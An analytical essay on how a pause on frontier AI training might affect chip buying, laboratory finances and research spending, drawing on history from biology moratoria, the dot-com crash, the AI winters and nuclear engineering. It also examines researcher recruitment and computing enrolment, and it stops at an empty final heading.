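In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared new export controls. About $1 billion worth were due that year and the rest in 2024. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and blocked further sales of the A800, the main chip in the orders. Ordering early therefore helped a buyer only if the chips arrived before sales were blocked.

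Chinese chip makers also bought equipment early. ASML's annual reports put its sales to China at €2.9 billion in 2022, €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024. The Netherlands introduced new licensing rules for some of ASML's machines in September 2023. Stockpiling explains only part of the increase, because ASML was also filling earlier Chinese orders. IBTimes Australia reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. That would be about €9 billion, so Chinese demand did not collapse after the rush.

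Stockpiling chips is expensive because newer ones soon offer more computing power for the same money. Suppose a company won't need a chip for a year, after which the chip will bring in $37,000 over the rest of its life. The chip costs $30,000 now. If price-performance improves by 49 percent over the year, the same computing power will then cost about $20,000. Buying now also costs $3,000 in interest, so the company makes $4,000, compared with nearly $17,000 if it waits and can still buy.

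Buying a chip a year early and leaving it idle makes sense only if the company sees at least a 76 percent chance that sales will be banned. If the company can earn $10,000 by using the chip during that year, a 17 percent chance is enough. Chinese companies had immediate uses for their chips, so buying early was much less risky for them.

### The green paradox

Climate economists have studied a similar problem. Hans-Werner Sinn popularized the term "green paradox" for the possibility that plans for stricter climate policy increase emissions at first, because owners of oil and coal expect to earn less from these fuels later and so extract more now.

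The evidence for a large effect is weak. In *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (2014), Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf studied American coal between the passage of the Acid Rain Program in 1990 and its start in 1995. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, and total coal use may have increased. But power plants did not burn more of the high-sulphur coal that the program would penalize most. Other regulations and market conditions seem to have prevented such an increase.

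Unlike coal, next year's supply of AI chips can't be produced early. When fabs are full, a rush of orders mostly raises prices and changes who gets the chips. Training is easier to bring forward. If a developer plans a year-long run on 100,000 chips and learns that a ban will begin in six months, it could try to finish in time by using 200,000. A model completed before the deadline would be especially valuable because competitors could not release a stronger one during the pause. The developer would probably rent the extra chips, and would then have to give up 200,000 chips instead of 100,000 when the ban began.

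What companies rush to do would therefore depend on what they expect governments to restrict.

| Expected restriction | What companies would hurry to do | Effect on investment before it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on frontier training | Finish training runs and generate data | Higher rental prices, but few extra chips unless notice is long |
| Cap on chip purchases or production | Buy chips they can keep | More chip orders, and more output if factories have room |
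| Cap based on how many chips each company owns | Buy chips to raise their own limit | The strongest reason to buy early |
| Ban on new fabs that exempts those under construction | Break ground sooner | More spending on fabs, even on doubtful projects |

An expected pause would initially raise chip investment if buyers could keep using chips bought before the deadline and had enough time to receive them. Buying and installing chips takes about six months to a year, so with three months' notice, buyers could do little except outbid each other. In early 2027, with factories full, even a year's notice would lead to few additional chips. The same notice in 2029 could lead to many more, because new fabs should be opening by then. Meanwhile, investment in fabs due to open after the deadline would probably fall, unless their owners expected the pause to end before they had chips to sell.

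## What happens to research funding

A ban on frontier training would leave developers with research budgets that they could not spend as planned. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports from leaked accounts that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024 and about one and a half times its 2025 revenue. Customers and investors pay for nearly all research on this scale, while governments and charities pay for much smaller projects, many of them in universities.

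### Money from customers

Anthropic's revenue now almost covers its costs, including research. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI is much further from breaking even. It had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the same quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) gives a lower loss of $10.9 billion, probably because it excludes the shares OpenAI gives its staff.

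A pause would cut little research spending in its first months, because much of the money pays for computing that developers have already agreed to rent. Computing accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic could leave some of its contracts, but that it owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, no matter how little computing it uses.

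Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is more flexible. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If a pause began early in 2027, Anthropic could save about $37 billion a year from that summer. It would still have to pay for most of its other chips and find something else to run on them.

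Revenue could fall faster than these costs. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

### Money from investors

New investment would probably respond fastest, because investors can decline to join the next funding round. OpenAI needs new investors most. Dina reports that it expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. The total for the two years has barely changed since February, when OpenAI expected to use $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026).

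OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, which would cover both years if the investors have paid in full. But its forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion. If a pause held revenue to $70 billion and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would need another $35 billion, nearly twice what it spent on research in 2025. It is already struggling to raise $20 billion, which would last six months at the expected rate. Sostav reports that the first $11 billion has arrived, and Dina reports that OpenAI has given investors more time to provide the rest.

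Anthropic could go much longer without new investors. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, Mowshowitz reports. Its stock-market listing and a private share sale raised $107.3 billion in November, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). About $105 billion of this went to the company and the rest to its founders. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Together, the June balance and the $105 billion could cover those contracts for more than two years without any revenue, ignoring fees and spending since June.

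The listing also gives some evidence of how investors react to delays. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them it had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. They still paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70–78. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October, but only after seeing financial details. However, these investors were not accepting a long pause. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

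### Would slower research help the laboratories?

A pause that bound every developer could let them all spend less without losing customers to one another. Suppose two laboratories each spend $10 billion a year on stronger models. If only one stopped, it would lose customers to the other. If both stopped, each would save $10 billion a year without that loss.

*AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that a coordinated slowdown could give laboratories financial breathing room, but finds no public evidence that costs motivated September's calls for one. The savings could be large, since training accounted for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion that OpenAI expected in February to spend on training and running models through 2030. But OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 even if its research had cost nothing.

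The opposite argument is that laboratories need continued progress to justify their prices and valuations. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic would not lose all of this revenue in a pause, since many customers had moved from an older Claude model to a newer one. Models that anyone can download are a greater threat. Epoch AI estimates that these models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If their developers could keep improving them to the level where the leaders had stopped, they would reach it within months, and the leaders would have to cut prices.

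Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, and spent at least 36 cents on computing for research and internal use. If Anthropic halved its prices and customers used the same amount, each of those dollars would become 50 cents, leaving 35 cents after the 15 cents of serving costs, which would not cover that computing. Greater use could make up the difference. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst quoted by Yeni Şafak, thinks even a 90 percent price cut would not reduce total AI spending if use keeps growing at its current pace.

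A short pause could therefore improve laboratories' finances. If the pause lasted several years, lower prices would probably cancel much of the saving, and investors would have to value the laboratories without the stronger models they had expected.

### Governments and charities

A pause on frontier training would hardly restrict publicly funded research, because few universities can afford to train a frontier model. In July 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $100 million for AI research institutes, about half a percent of what OpenAI spent on research that year. Governments could redirect money into safety research or the inspection of data centres, but they usually set budgets a year ahead and award grants for several years, so most of the money would arrive after a six-month pause had ended.

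Charities can act within months. In early 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. But some charitable money depends on the success of AI companies. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each 1 percent of the company they give would be worth $15 billion. If the shares fell by 69 percent, as shares in frontier laboratories do in the private investor's stock-market model, it would be worth less than $5 billion. A pause could therefore reduce donations to safety research while giving researchers more time to use them.

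### Where developers would redirect their research

The laboratories' own computing budgets are the largest possible source of money for safety research. If Anthropic had devoted 25 percent of its computing to safety in the first half of 2026, as in the AI Futures Project's example, it would have spent about $2.2 billion, more than 50 times Open Philanthropy's offer. Laboratories could switch chips to safety research within days, but researchers would need much longer to design enough useful experiments.

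Without such a rule, developers would probably prefer work that earns money, such as new applications. They can change direction quickly under financial pressure. Jacobs reports that in 2026 OpenAI shut down its video model Sora and concentrated on products for businesses and software developers.

Research on smaller models and more efficient algorithms would be especially attractive because it makes customers cheaper to serve. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 costs about 25 percent less than Fable 5 for typical workloads, partly because it is more efficient. Most pause proposals would allow this research, although some of the same methods also make the next model cheaper to train.

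### Better algorithms from few chips

How much researchers could achieve without frontier training depends on how much computing their experiments need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All concerned pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. He used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware, but some papers gave too little information for one of the two estimates.

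The table converts four of his estimates into H100s, using his figure of about 1,000 trillion operations a second for each chip.

| Innovation | Purpose | Time for all experiments on one H100 at peak speed | Speed of the original hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces that a model can process | 2.5 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The basic design of modern language models | 11 hours | 0.09 |
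| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the Transformer | 7 days | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

ZeRO's developers needed many chips but little computation, because they only had to show that training worked across a large cluster, without completing a long training run. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations.

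Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more computing operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A limit of eight H100s gives a similar result. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, researchers could have developed at least half of the innovations in secret.

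Such limits may become more effective. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations. Barnett thinks limits at this level might slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times lower than the computing that developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

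The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later tests on larger models, so the real work used more computing. But researchers could use less if they had to, by running smaller experiments and abandoning poor ideas sooner. Barnett expects scarcity to push them towards innovations that suit small budgets. The sample also excludes the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as reinforcement learning and other training that follows pretraining.

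A greater weakness is that the study counts every innovation equally. If the half that needed more computing produced 90 percent of the improvement, a strict limit would slow progress far more than the count suggests. The study doesn't refute the forum participant's view that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, but it shows that researchers can make important discoveries, including the Transformer, with little compute.

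### How cheaper research could shorten the catch-up

Algorithms found during a pause would let developers do more with the same chips when training resumed. The combined gain is

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, given the threefold yearly gain in efficiency and fivefold growth in training compute cited earlier. The table applies this to a two-year pause in which spending on chips stays flat, so the world's stock of chips grows to 3.8 times its starting size. In this scenario, developers use the same share of the stock for training after the pause as before it.

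| Algorithmic progress during the pause | Gain in efficiency | Gain in effective compute | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.8 | 18 months |
| Half the normal rate | 3 | 11 | 13 months |
| Normal rate | 9 | 34 | 8 months |

With no algorithmic progress, the extra chips let developers recover about six of the 24 months lost to the pause. If algorithms improve at half the normal rate, developers recover almost 11 months. Moving money from large training runs to efficiency research could therefore shorten the delay without anyone breaking the rules. The estimate overstates how fast developers could use the new methods, because they would first have to test them at full scale, which the pause had prevented.

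Spending on applications would have a less direct effect, mainly by bringing in revenue to buy more chips. Safety research could also shorten the catch-up if it made models more reliable or easier to train.

### Three restrictions in biology

Biologists have worked under several temporary restrictions, which give some idea of how researchers and their funders respond. The most recent covered gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals.

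| Restriction | Length | What it stopped | Clearest measure of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant-DNA moratorium | July 1974–February 1975 | Certain experiments, by voluntary agreement | None, because it was too short to stand out in yearly funding |
| US limits on stem-cell funding | August 2001–March 2009 | Federal money for research on newer human embryonic cell lines | US research 35–40 percent below its expected level |
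| US gain-of-function pause | October 2014–December 2017 | New federal money for making influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | About 20 projects affected, of which about half later received exemptions |

The recombinant-DNA moratorium did little lasting damage to the field. Researchers kept their grants and could do other experiments, and in 1976 investors helped found Genentech, the first major company to use the technology. But the safety rules that followed changed how scientists worked. *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), by the journalist Stephen Hall, describes the race to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team took its experiments to a military laboratory in England that met the strictest American safety standard. Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, which avoided the strictest rules, and succeeded first.

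The limits on stem-cell research are the best-measured case. President George W. Bush allowed federal funding only for research on cell lines that already existed on 9 August 2001. National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding for human embryonic stem-cell research still rose from about $10 million in 2002 to $42 million in 2007, because work on the permitted lines was expanding. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern used citations to estimate how much American research there would have been without the limits. Actual research fell 35–40 percent short of that estimate, mostly from 2001 to 2003. It recovered while the limits were still in force, mainly at elite universities and among Americans who worked with foreign partners.

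Other funders replaced some of the federal money. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over about ten years, although lawsuits delayed much of the spending until 2007. Scientists with both private and federal money had to keep the work funded by each separate, and some universities built duplicate laboratories. President Obama lifted the federal funding limits in 2009, but a court blocked funding for about two weeks in 2010, so researchers could not be sure that the change would last.

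The gain-of-function pause affected fewer people, but for some of them it lasted longer than the official period. Influenza researchers had already agreed to a 60-day halt in January 2012, which they extended to a year. When the government ended its own pause in 2017, it began to review risky projects one by one, and by early 2019 it had approved two influenza projects. One was at a Dutch laboratory that had relied on American money. There is little evidence that private donors or other governments took over the stopped work.

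### Why AI might respond differently

The stem-cell and gain-of-function restrictions applied to federal money, so scientists who found another funder could legally continue. A pause on frontier AI would forbid training whoever paid for it, so replacement funding would matter only in places or at model sizes that the pause did not cover. Even there, few funders could match what the AI laboratories spend. California's stem-cell programme came to about $300 million a year, which was seven times what NIH spent on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2007 but less than 2 percent of OpenAI's research budget in 2025.

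AI developers also have much more to protect than a university laboratory that loses a grant, including customers for their existing models, long contracts for chips and investors who expect growth. They could therefore pay researchers to work on permitted problems during a long pause, as long as sales held up. The biologists' experience suggests that the best-funded groups, which in AI are the companies a pause is meant to slow down, would adapt first.

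## What happens to recruitment and the training of researchers

A laboratory can continue its research through a pause only if it keeps its staff or replaces those who leave. Its potential hires over the next ten years include engineers at other companies, doctoral students and teenagers who have not yet chosen a subject. A pause would affect each group at a different speed.

### How long each stage takes

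| Stage | Usual length | When a pause would start to show |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree in the US | Four years | In subject choices the next autumn, in graduates four years later |
| Doctorate in computing | Five to six years | In admissions the next autumn, in new doctorates five or six years later |
| Filling a post at a laboratory | A few weeks to several months | Within days or weeks |
| Changing employers | Two weeks' to three months' notice | Within weeks |
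| Moving to another country | Several months for a visa | Within a year |
| Leaving the field | No fixed time | Over months or years |

A laboratory can stop hiring as soon as its managers decide to. In July 2025, for example, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. The next month Meta froze hiring in its AI division, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there.

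Universities can't quickly change the number of new doctorates, because the people who will finish in 2027 mostly started around 2021 or 2022. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers North American departments that award computing doctorates. Among departments that report every year, the number of new doctoral students in computer science fell by 15 percent in 2025, but the number of doctorates awarded rose by 16 percent to a record 1,351, as the large intakes of 2020 to 2022 began to graduate.

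The departments in the survey had about 17,000 doctoral students in computer science, including about 2,800 new ones. So even if universities admitted no new doctoral students during a two-year pause, they would keep awarding doctorates throughout it and for several years afterwards. Few of these students train frontier models, and most could continue their work. They would be more likely to suffer if a supervisor left or a grant ran out.

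Few people who earn computing doctorates in the United States leave the country for their first job. Among 2025 graduates whose location is known, 93 percent stayed and 1.6 percent went to China, the Computing Research Association reports. If a pause in the United States alone multiplied China's share by five, that share would still be only 8 percent. Experienced foreign staff might leave faster. People on an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually have 60 days to find another sponsor after losing a job, which would be difficult if every laboratory had stopped hiring.

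### The number of doctoral places

Interest in AI research is not the main limit on the number of doctoral students. In the departments that report every year, doctoral applications rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, with most of the growth coming from abroad. The number of new computer science students, however, was 16 percent lower in 2025 than at its peak in 2021. There were more than 20 applications for each new student, so even if each candidate applied to ten departments, there would be about two candidates for every place.

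A pause that deterred a third of applicants might therefore leave the size of the intake almost unchanged, although departments would have fewer strong candidates to choose from. A loss of grants would do more damage. Maryland Today's *UMD Among Top 5 Doctorate Producers in 5 Critical Tech Areas* cites researchers who found that the US federal government supports 40 percent of doctoral trainees in science and engineering, and who suggested that extra funding raises the number of doctorates roughly one for one. A pause on frontier training would hardly affect public research grants, which is a reason to expect doctoral entry to hold up.

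The number of these people who specialize in AI depends on the definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 6,000 US doctorates in 2024 in subjects related to AI software, including parts of mathematics and general computing. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) gives 4,854 for 2022, about 20 percent more than in 2014. A much narrower count, based on the Computing Research Association's surveys, is 442 new AI specialists who took jobs in industry, universities or government in the United States and Canada in 2024.

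The total was 22 percent higher than in 2022, but industry hired only eight more people (288 instead of 280), while the number who went to universities rose from 79 to 145. Universities could therefore take in some of the people laboratories stopped hiring, at least when the numbers are this small.

### Would fewer people want to join?

People who expect a pause to reduce recruitment point to pay, prestige and vacancies. Frontier laboratories pay their staff largely in shares. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 in salary and $600,000 in shares a year. If the shares lose 69 percent of their value, as in the private investor's stock-market model, total pay falls from $1 million to $586,000. Shares that employees have yet to receive would also be worth less, which would give employees less reason to stay. The researcher also loses the chance to work on the strongest model in the world, which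 was probably part of the job's appeal.

A pause might instead draw attention to AI and bring money into safety research. Students might see a government halt as proof that the subject matters. The surge in doctoral applications after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is consistent with this, although some graduates may have applied because they could not find jobs. Attention would not create research posts without funding. At $200,000 a year for each researcher's salary and overheads, the $40 million that Open Philanthropy offered in 2025 would pay for 200 people for one year. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety worldwide, so another 200 would be a substantial addition. A few laboratories could add more people, and sooner, by moving their existing staff to safety research.

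A pause could draw some people into AI research while pushing others out. Applications to study AI might rise while senior engineers left the laboratories, or commercial hiring might stop while charities created new research posts. The reactions of students and researchers to earlier slumps give some idea of which effect would be larger.

### Computing after the dot-com crash

The boom in internet companies ended in March 2000. By October 2002 the Nasdaq share index had lost 78 percent of its value, and fewer American students were choosing computer science.

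| Measure | Peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq index | March 2000 | Low in October 2002 |
| Hiring by the computing industry | Around 2000 | Back at its earlier rate by 2004 |
| New computer science majors | 15,958 in 2000 | 7,915 in 2007, after levelling off in 2006 |
| Bachelor's degrees in computer science | About 14,000 in 2003–04 | 8,021 in 2006–07 and still falling |
| Majors per department | 398 in 2001 | 192 in 2006; above the old peak from 2013 |

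The figures for new majors and degrees come from the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008) and cover only departments that award doctorates. The figures for the average department come from the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018).

The number of computer science degrees peaked more than three years after the number of new majors did. First-year students' plans were an even earlier sign of the decline. The Computing Research Association's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005) reports that the share who intended to study computer science fell by over 60 percent between 2000 and 2004, and that such plans had accurately predicted the number of degrees four to five years later.

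A shortage of jobs explains only the first part of the slump. Stanford University's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* calls the slow recovery the hardest part to explain, because employers were hiring again by 2004 but students did not return in large numbers until after 2007. Many people believed that programming jobs would move to countries with lower wages or that software would replace programmers. A 2006 report by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists, found more such jobs in the United States than at the height of the boom, but this changed few students' minds. Part of the fall was a correction, since the number of graduates had been growing by 15 percent a year.

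In 2007–08, the number of new computing doctorates rose by 5.7 percent to 1,877, while the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science fell by another 10 percent, according to the Computing Research Association's *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends from the 2007-2008 CRA Taulbee Survey*. Many of these doctoral students had probably started in about 2002, when a weak job market made staying at university more attractive. If a pause stopped laboratories from hiring new graduates, some of those graduates might start doctorates instead.

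The dot-com crash was much broader than a pause on frontier training would be. It destroyed companies that employed ordinary programmers, whereas a pause would leave existing AI products on sale. But the crash shows a field can keep losing students for several years after employers want to hire again.

### The AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. Popular histories list two, but the first is doubtful. The leading laboratories did find funding harder to get after a critical 1973 British report by the mathematician James Lighthill and a US law that tied military research money more closely to military needs. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh looked for signs of a wider decline. Membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500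 in 1978, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

These figures show that interest in a field can grow while its best-known laboratories lose money. The big military contracts had gone to only a few institutions, and many newcomers worked elsewhere. The figures do not show that the funding cuts were harmless, because joining a society is much easier than becoming a researcher, and computing as a whole was expanding.

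AI slumped in the late 1980s, after companies had rushed to build expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1984 anyone with a few months' experience of AI could find well-paid work, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The market then collapsed because the systems needed so many specialists to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also scaled back its AI programme and abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

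Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after its 1986 peak, did not reach its low until around 1999 and recovered fully in the early 2010s. Haigh found no evidence that established professors left AI in large numbers or that universities dropped AI courses. But grants became scarcer, according to Communications of the ACM, leaving fewer opportunities for doctoral students and postdocs. The slump therefore affected people at the start of their careers more than those with permanent posts.

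The fall in attendance had other causes besides lost funding. Conferences had attracted salespeople and corporate staff during the boom, and some researchers continued their work under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Computer science was also shrinking after expanding faster than universities could hire teachers. Finally, expert systems had disappointed their buyers, but a pause imposed on successful products would not give customers that reason to leave.

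### Nuclear engineering without new reactors

American utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the late 2000s, and they cancelled almost all of those ordered after 1973. Nuclear engineering departments shrank slowly. Universities awarded roughly 120 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2001, according to surveys by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education. That was close to the low point, and it came more than 20 years after the orders had stopped.

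The delay was so long partly because builders were still finishing earlier orders in the 1980s, and about 100 operating reactors and the navy still needed engineers. Serving existing AI customers could similarly keep much of the AI workforce employed during a pause.

The lack of orders was only one cause of the decline. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 damaged the subject's reputation, and the government cut its nuclear research budget in the 1990s. By 2015 the number of bachelor's degrees had risen to about 650 a year, although builders had started only four new reactors. Many older engineers were about to retire, the government had increased its support for university programmes, and students expected a nuclear revival, so they returned before the industry had grown much.

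### How students respond to expected pay

Economists have long disagreed about whether students choose a field based on current salaries or on what they expect to earn later. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976), Richard Freeman described a cycle in which high salaries attract too many students. They graduate together about four years later and push salaries down, which discourages the next group and eventually causes a shortage. In *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), Ryoo and Rosen also found that engineering enrolment was very sensitive to career prospects, but concluded that students look ahead to some extent.

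Other studies suggest that pay matters less. In *Choosing the Field of Study in Postsecondary Education* (2012), Beffy, Fougère and Maurel found that expected earnings had only a small effect on French students' choice of subject. In *Determinants of College Major Choice* (2015), Wiswall and Zafar told students at New York University what graduates in different subjects actually earned and recorded how their plans changed. Earnings made a difference, but the students' tastes mattered more.

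A simple calculation shows what is at stake for a pause:

percentage change in entrants = elasticity × percentage change in expected career pay

The elasticity, which measures how strongly students respond, is 1. The field has 100 researchers and normally gains eight a year. Pay falls by 30 percent during the pause and then recovers completely. Students study for four years, work for 30, and discount future income by 5 percent a year. The table shows how many researchers are missing once all the affected students would have graduated.

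| Length of pause | Students look ahead | Students go by current pay | Students go by current pay and stay away for three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Two years | 0 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Five years | 0.2 | 12 | 19 |

Students who look ahead would ignore a six-month or two-year pause, because it would be over before they graduated. Even a five-year pause would cost the first group only one year of reduced pay, or about 2 percent of their career earnings. This assumes they believe the announced end date. If they expected pay to stay 30 percent lower permanently, they would respond as strongly as the students who go by current pay.

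The last column adds the kind of delay that followed the dot-com crash. It shows that a six-month pause could do lasting harm to recruitment if it deterred students. But such a short pause would probably deter far fewer students than the crash did. It might also fall between two admission rounds and affect nobody.

All these numbers increase with the elasticity. If students chose based on current pay, a five-year pause would leave the field with about 1% fewer researchers at an elasticity of 0.1, which is consistent with the small effect found in France, and 24% fewer at an elasticity of 2. Doctoral entry would probably change less than these figures suggest, since departments have more applicants than places.

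If a pause reduced enrolment, the supply of graduates would not fall until years later. If it began in early 2027 and first affected that autumn's intake, the shortage of new bachelor's graduates would start in 2031 and the shortage of new doctorates around 2036. After a two-year pause, laboratories could restart with as many trained people as before and run short years later. In Freeman's cycle, high salaries would then attract another large group of students.

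### The present fall in computing enrolment

Computing is already losing students, even without a pause on frontier AI. Rembert reports in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that undergraduate enrolment fell by 18.4 percent and graduate enrolment by 27.1 percent in the two years to autumn 2026. The latest figures are preliminary and come from fewer than half the institutions that normally report, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). But enrolment has been falling for several terms. In spring 2026 it was down 8.4 percent at four-year institutions and 11.2 percent at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026).

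Immigration policy is a major cause of the fall in graduate student numbers. Stanford HAI reports that students from abroad earned 67 percent of US master's degrees in subjects related to AI software in 2024. If a third of them stopped coming, enrolment would drop by 22 percent even if every American student stayed. The Computing Research Association lists visa problems and the graduation of unusually large earlier intakes among the likely causes of a 26 percent fall in computer science master's enrolment in 2025.

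Visas explain little of the fall in undergraduate enrolment. Foreign students earned only 11 percent of the bachelor's degrees in those subjects, so losing a fifth of them would reduce enrolment by about 2 percent. The number of foreign undergraduates across all subjects rose by 3.2 percent in autumn 2025, according to KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026).

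Most of the undergraduate decline therefore comes from American students' choices, and AI's effect on junior jobs is one reason for those choices. Higher Ed Dive reports that unemployment among recent computer science graduates was 7 percent in 2024, about three percentage points above the overall rate. Stanford HAI finds that employment of the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, even as hiring for AI work has grown. Matthew Holsapple of the National Student Clearinghouse told KIOS that students see both layoffs at technology companies and the rise of AI. No one has measured how much of the undergraduate decline each has caused.

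Some students have only moved to a related subject. Jacobs reports in *Computer science enrollment falls across the University of California* that the university's number of computer science majors fell by 9 percent in two years. But about one in five applications to the San Diego campus's computer science department was for its new AI degree, and Berkeley officials think data science may have absorbed some of the loss elsewhere. The Computing Research Association reports that, in the Taulbee survey, new computer science majors fell by 12.9 percent in 2025 while new bachelor's students in all computing subjects rose by 1.2 percent. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of departments, which may explain part of the gap.

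These trends make it hard to judge a pause by enrolment figures. If computing enrolment fell by 10 percent in the first year of a pause, that would only match the existing decline. The pause might help enrolment slightly by keeping stronger coding models from taking over more junior work. But companies would still use existing models for work that new graduates could do, and would keep finding new uses for them.

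### Proposals to ban training and hiring

Some supporters of a long pause would welcome the loss of researchers. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one participant proposed dissolving the laboratories and making it illegal to found new ones. The ban would also cover investing in AI research, paying AI researchers, training to become one and training others. Until the ban was feasible, the participant would let only people with a security clearance learn advanced methods, and would have American and Chinese officials placed in each other's laboratories.

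The participant argues that AI advances because thousands of people build on each other's discoveries. Google published the Transformer's design, for example, and both OpenAI and Anthropic came to depend on it. Researchers who could not be paid, taught or told about new results would progress much more slowly. The participant would exempt theoretical work on making AI safe, which needs hardly any computing power.

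Another participant objected that the plan could help governments cheat. If American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient method and kept it from the public, each government could use it in a secret project, and outsiders would know too little to notice. The proposer admitted this would probably still end in disaster, and saw the plan's main benefit as delaying the discovery of such a method. The AI Futures Project's earlier objection to limits on speech also applies here.

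A ban on teaching would also be very hard to define. AI has been a core part of recommended computer science courses since 1991, and medicine, engineering and finance use the same mathematics. A narrow ban would miss people who learned the methods under another name, as many did during the second AI winter, while a broad one would end much of computer science teaching, including the training of the safety researchers and data-centre inspectors that a pause would need.

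A ban on hiring would take effect at once, but a ban on teaching would do very little for years, because the people who can build frontier models today would still know how and about 17,000 doctoral students are already partly trained. A teaching ban makes sense only as part of a pause meant to last decades. Over that time it would shrink the workforce, much as closing the fabs would shrink the chip supply, and a country that left the agreement would need many years to train replacements.

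### If AI does more of the research

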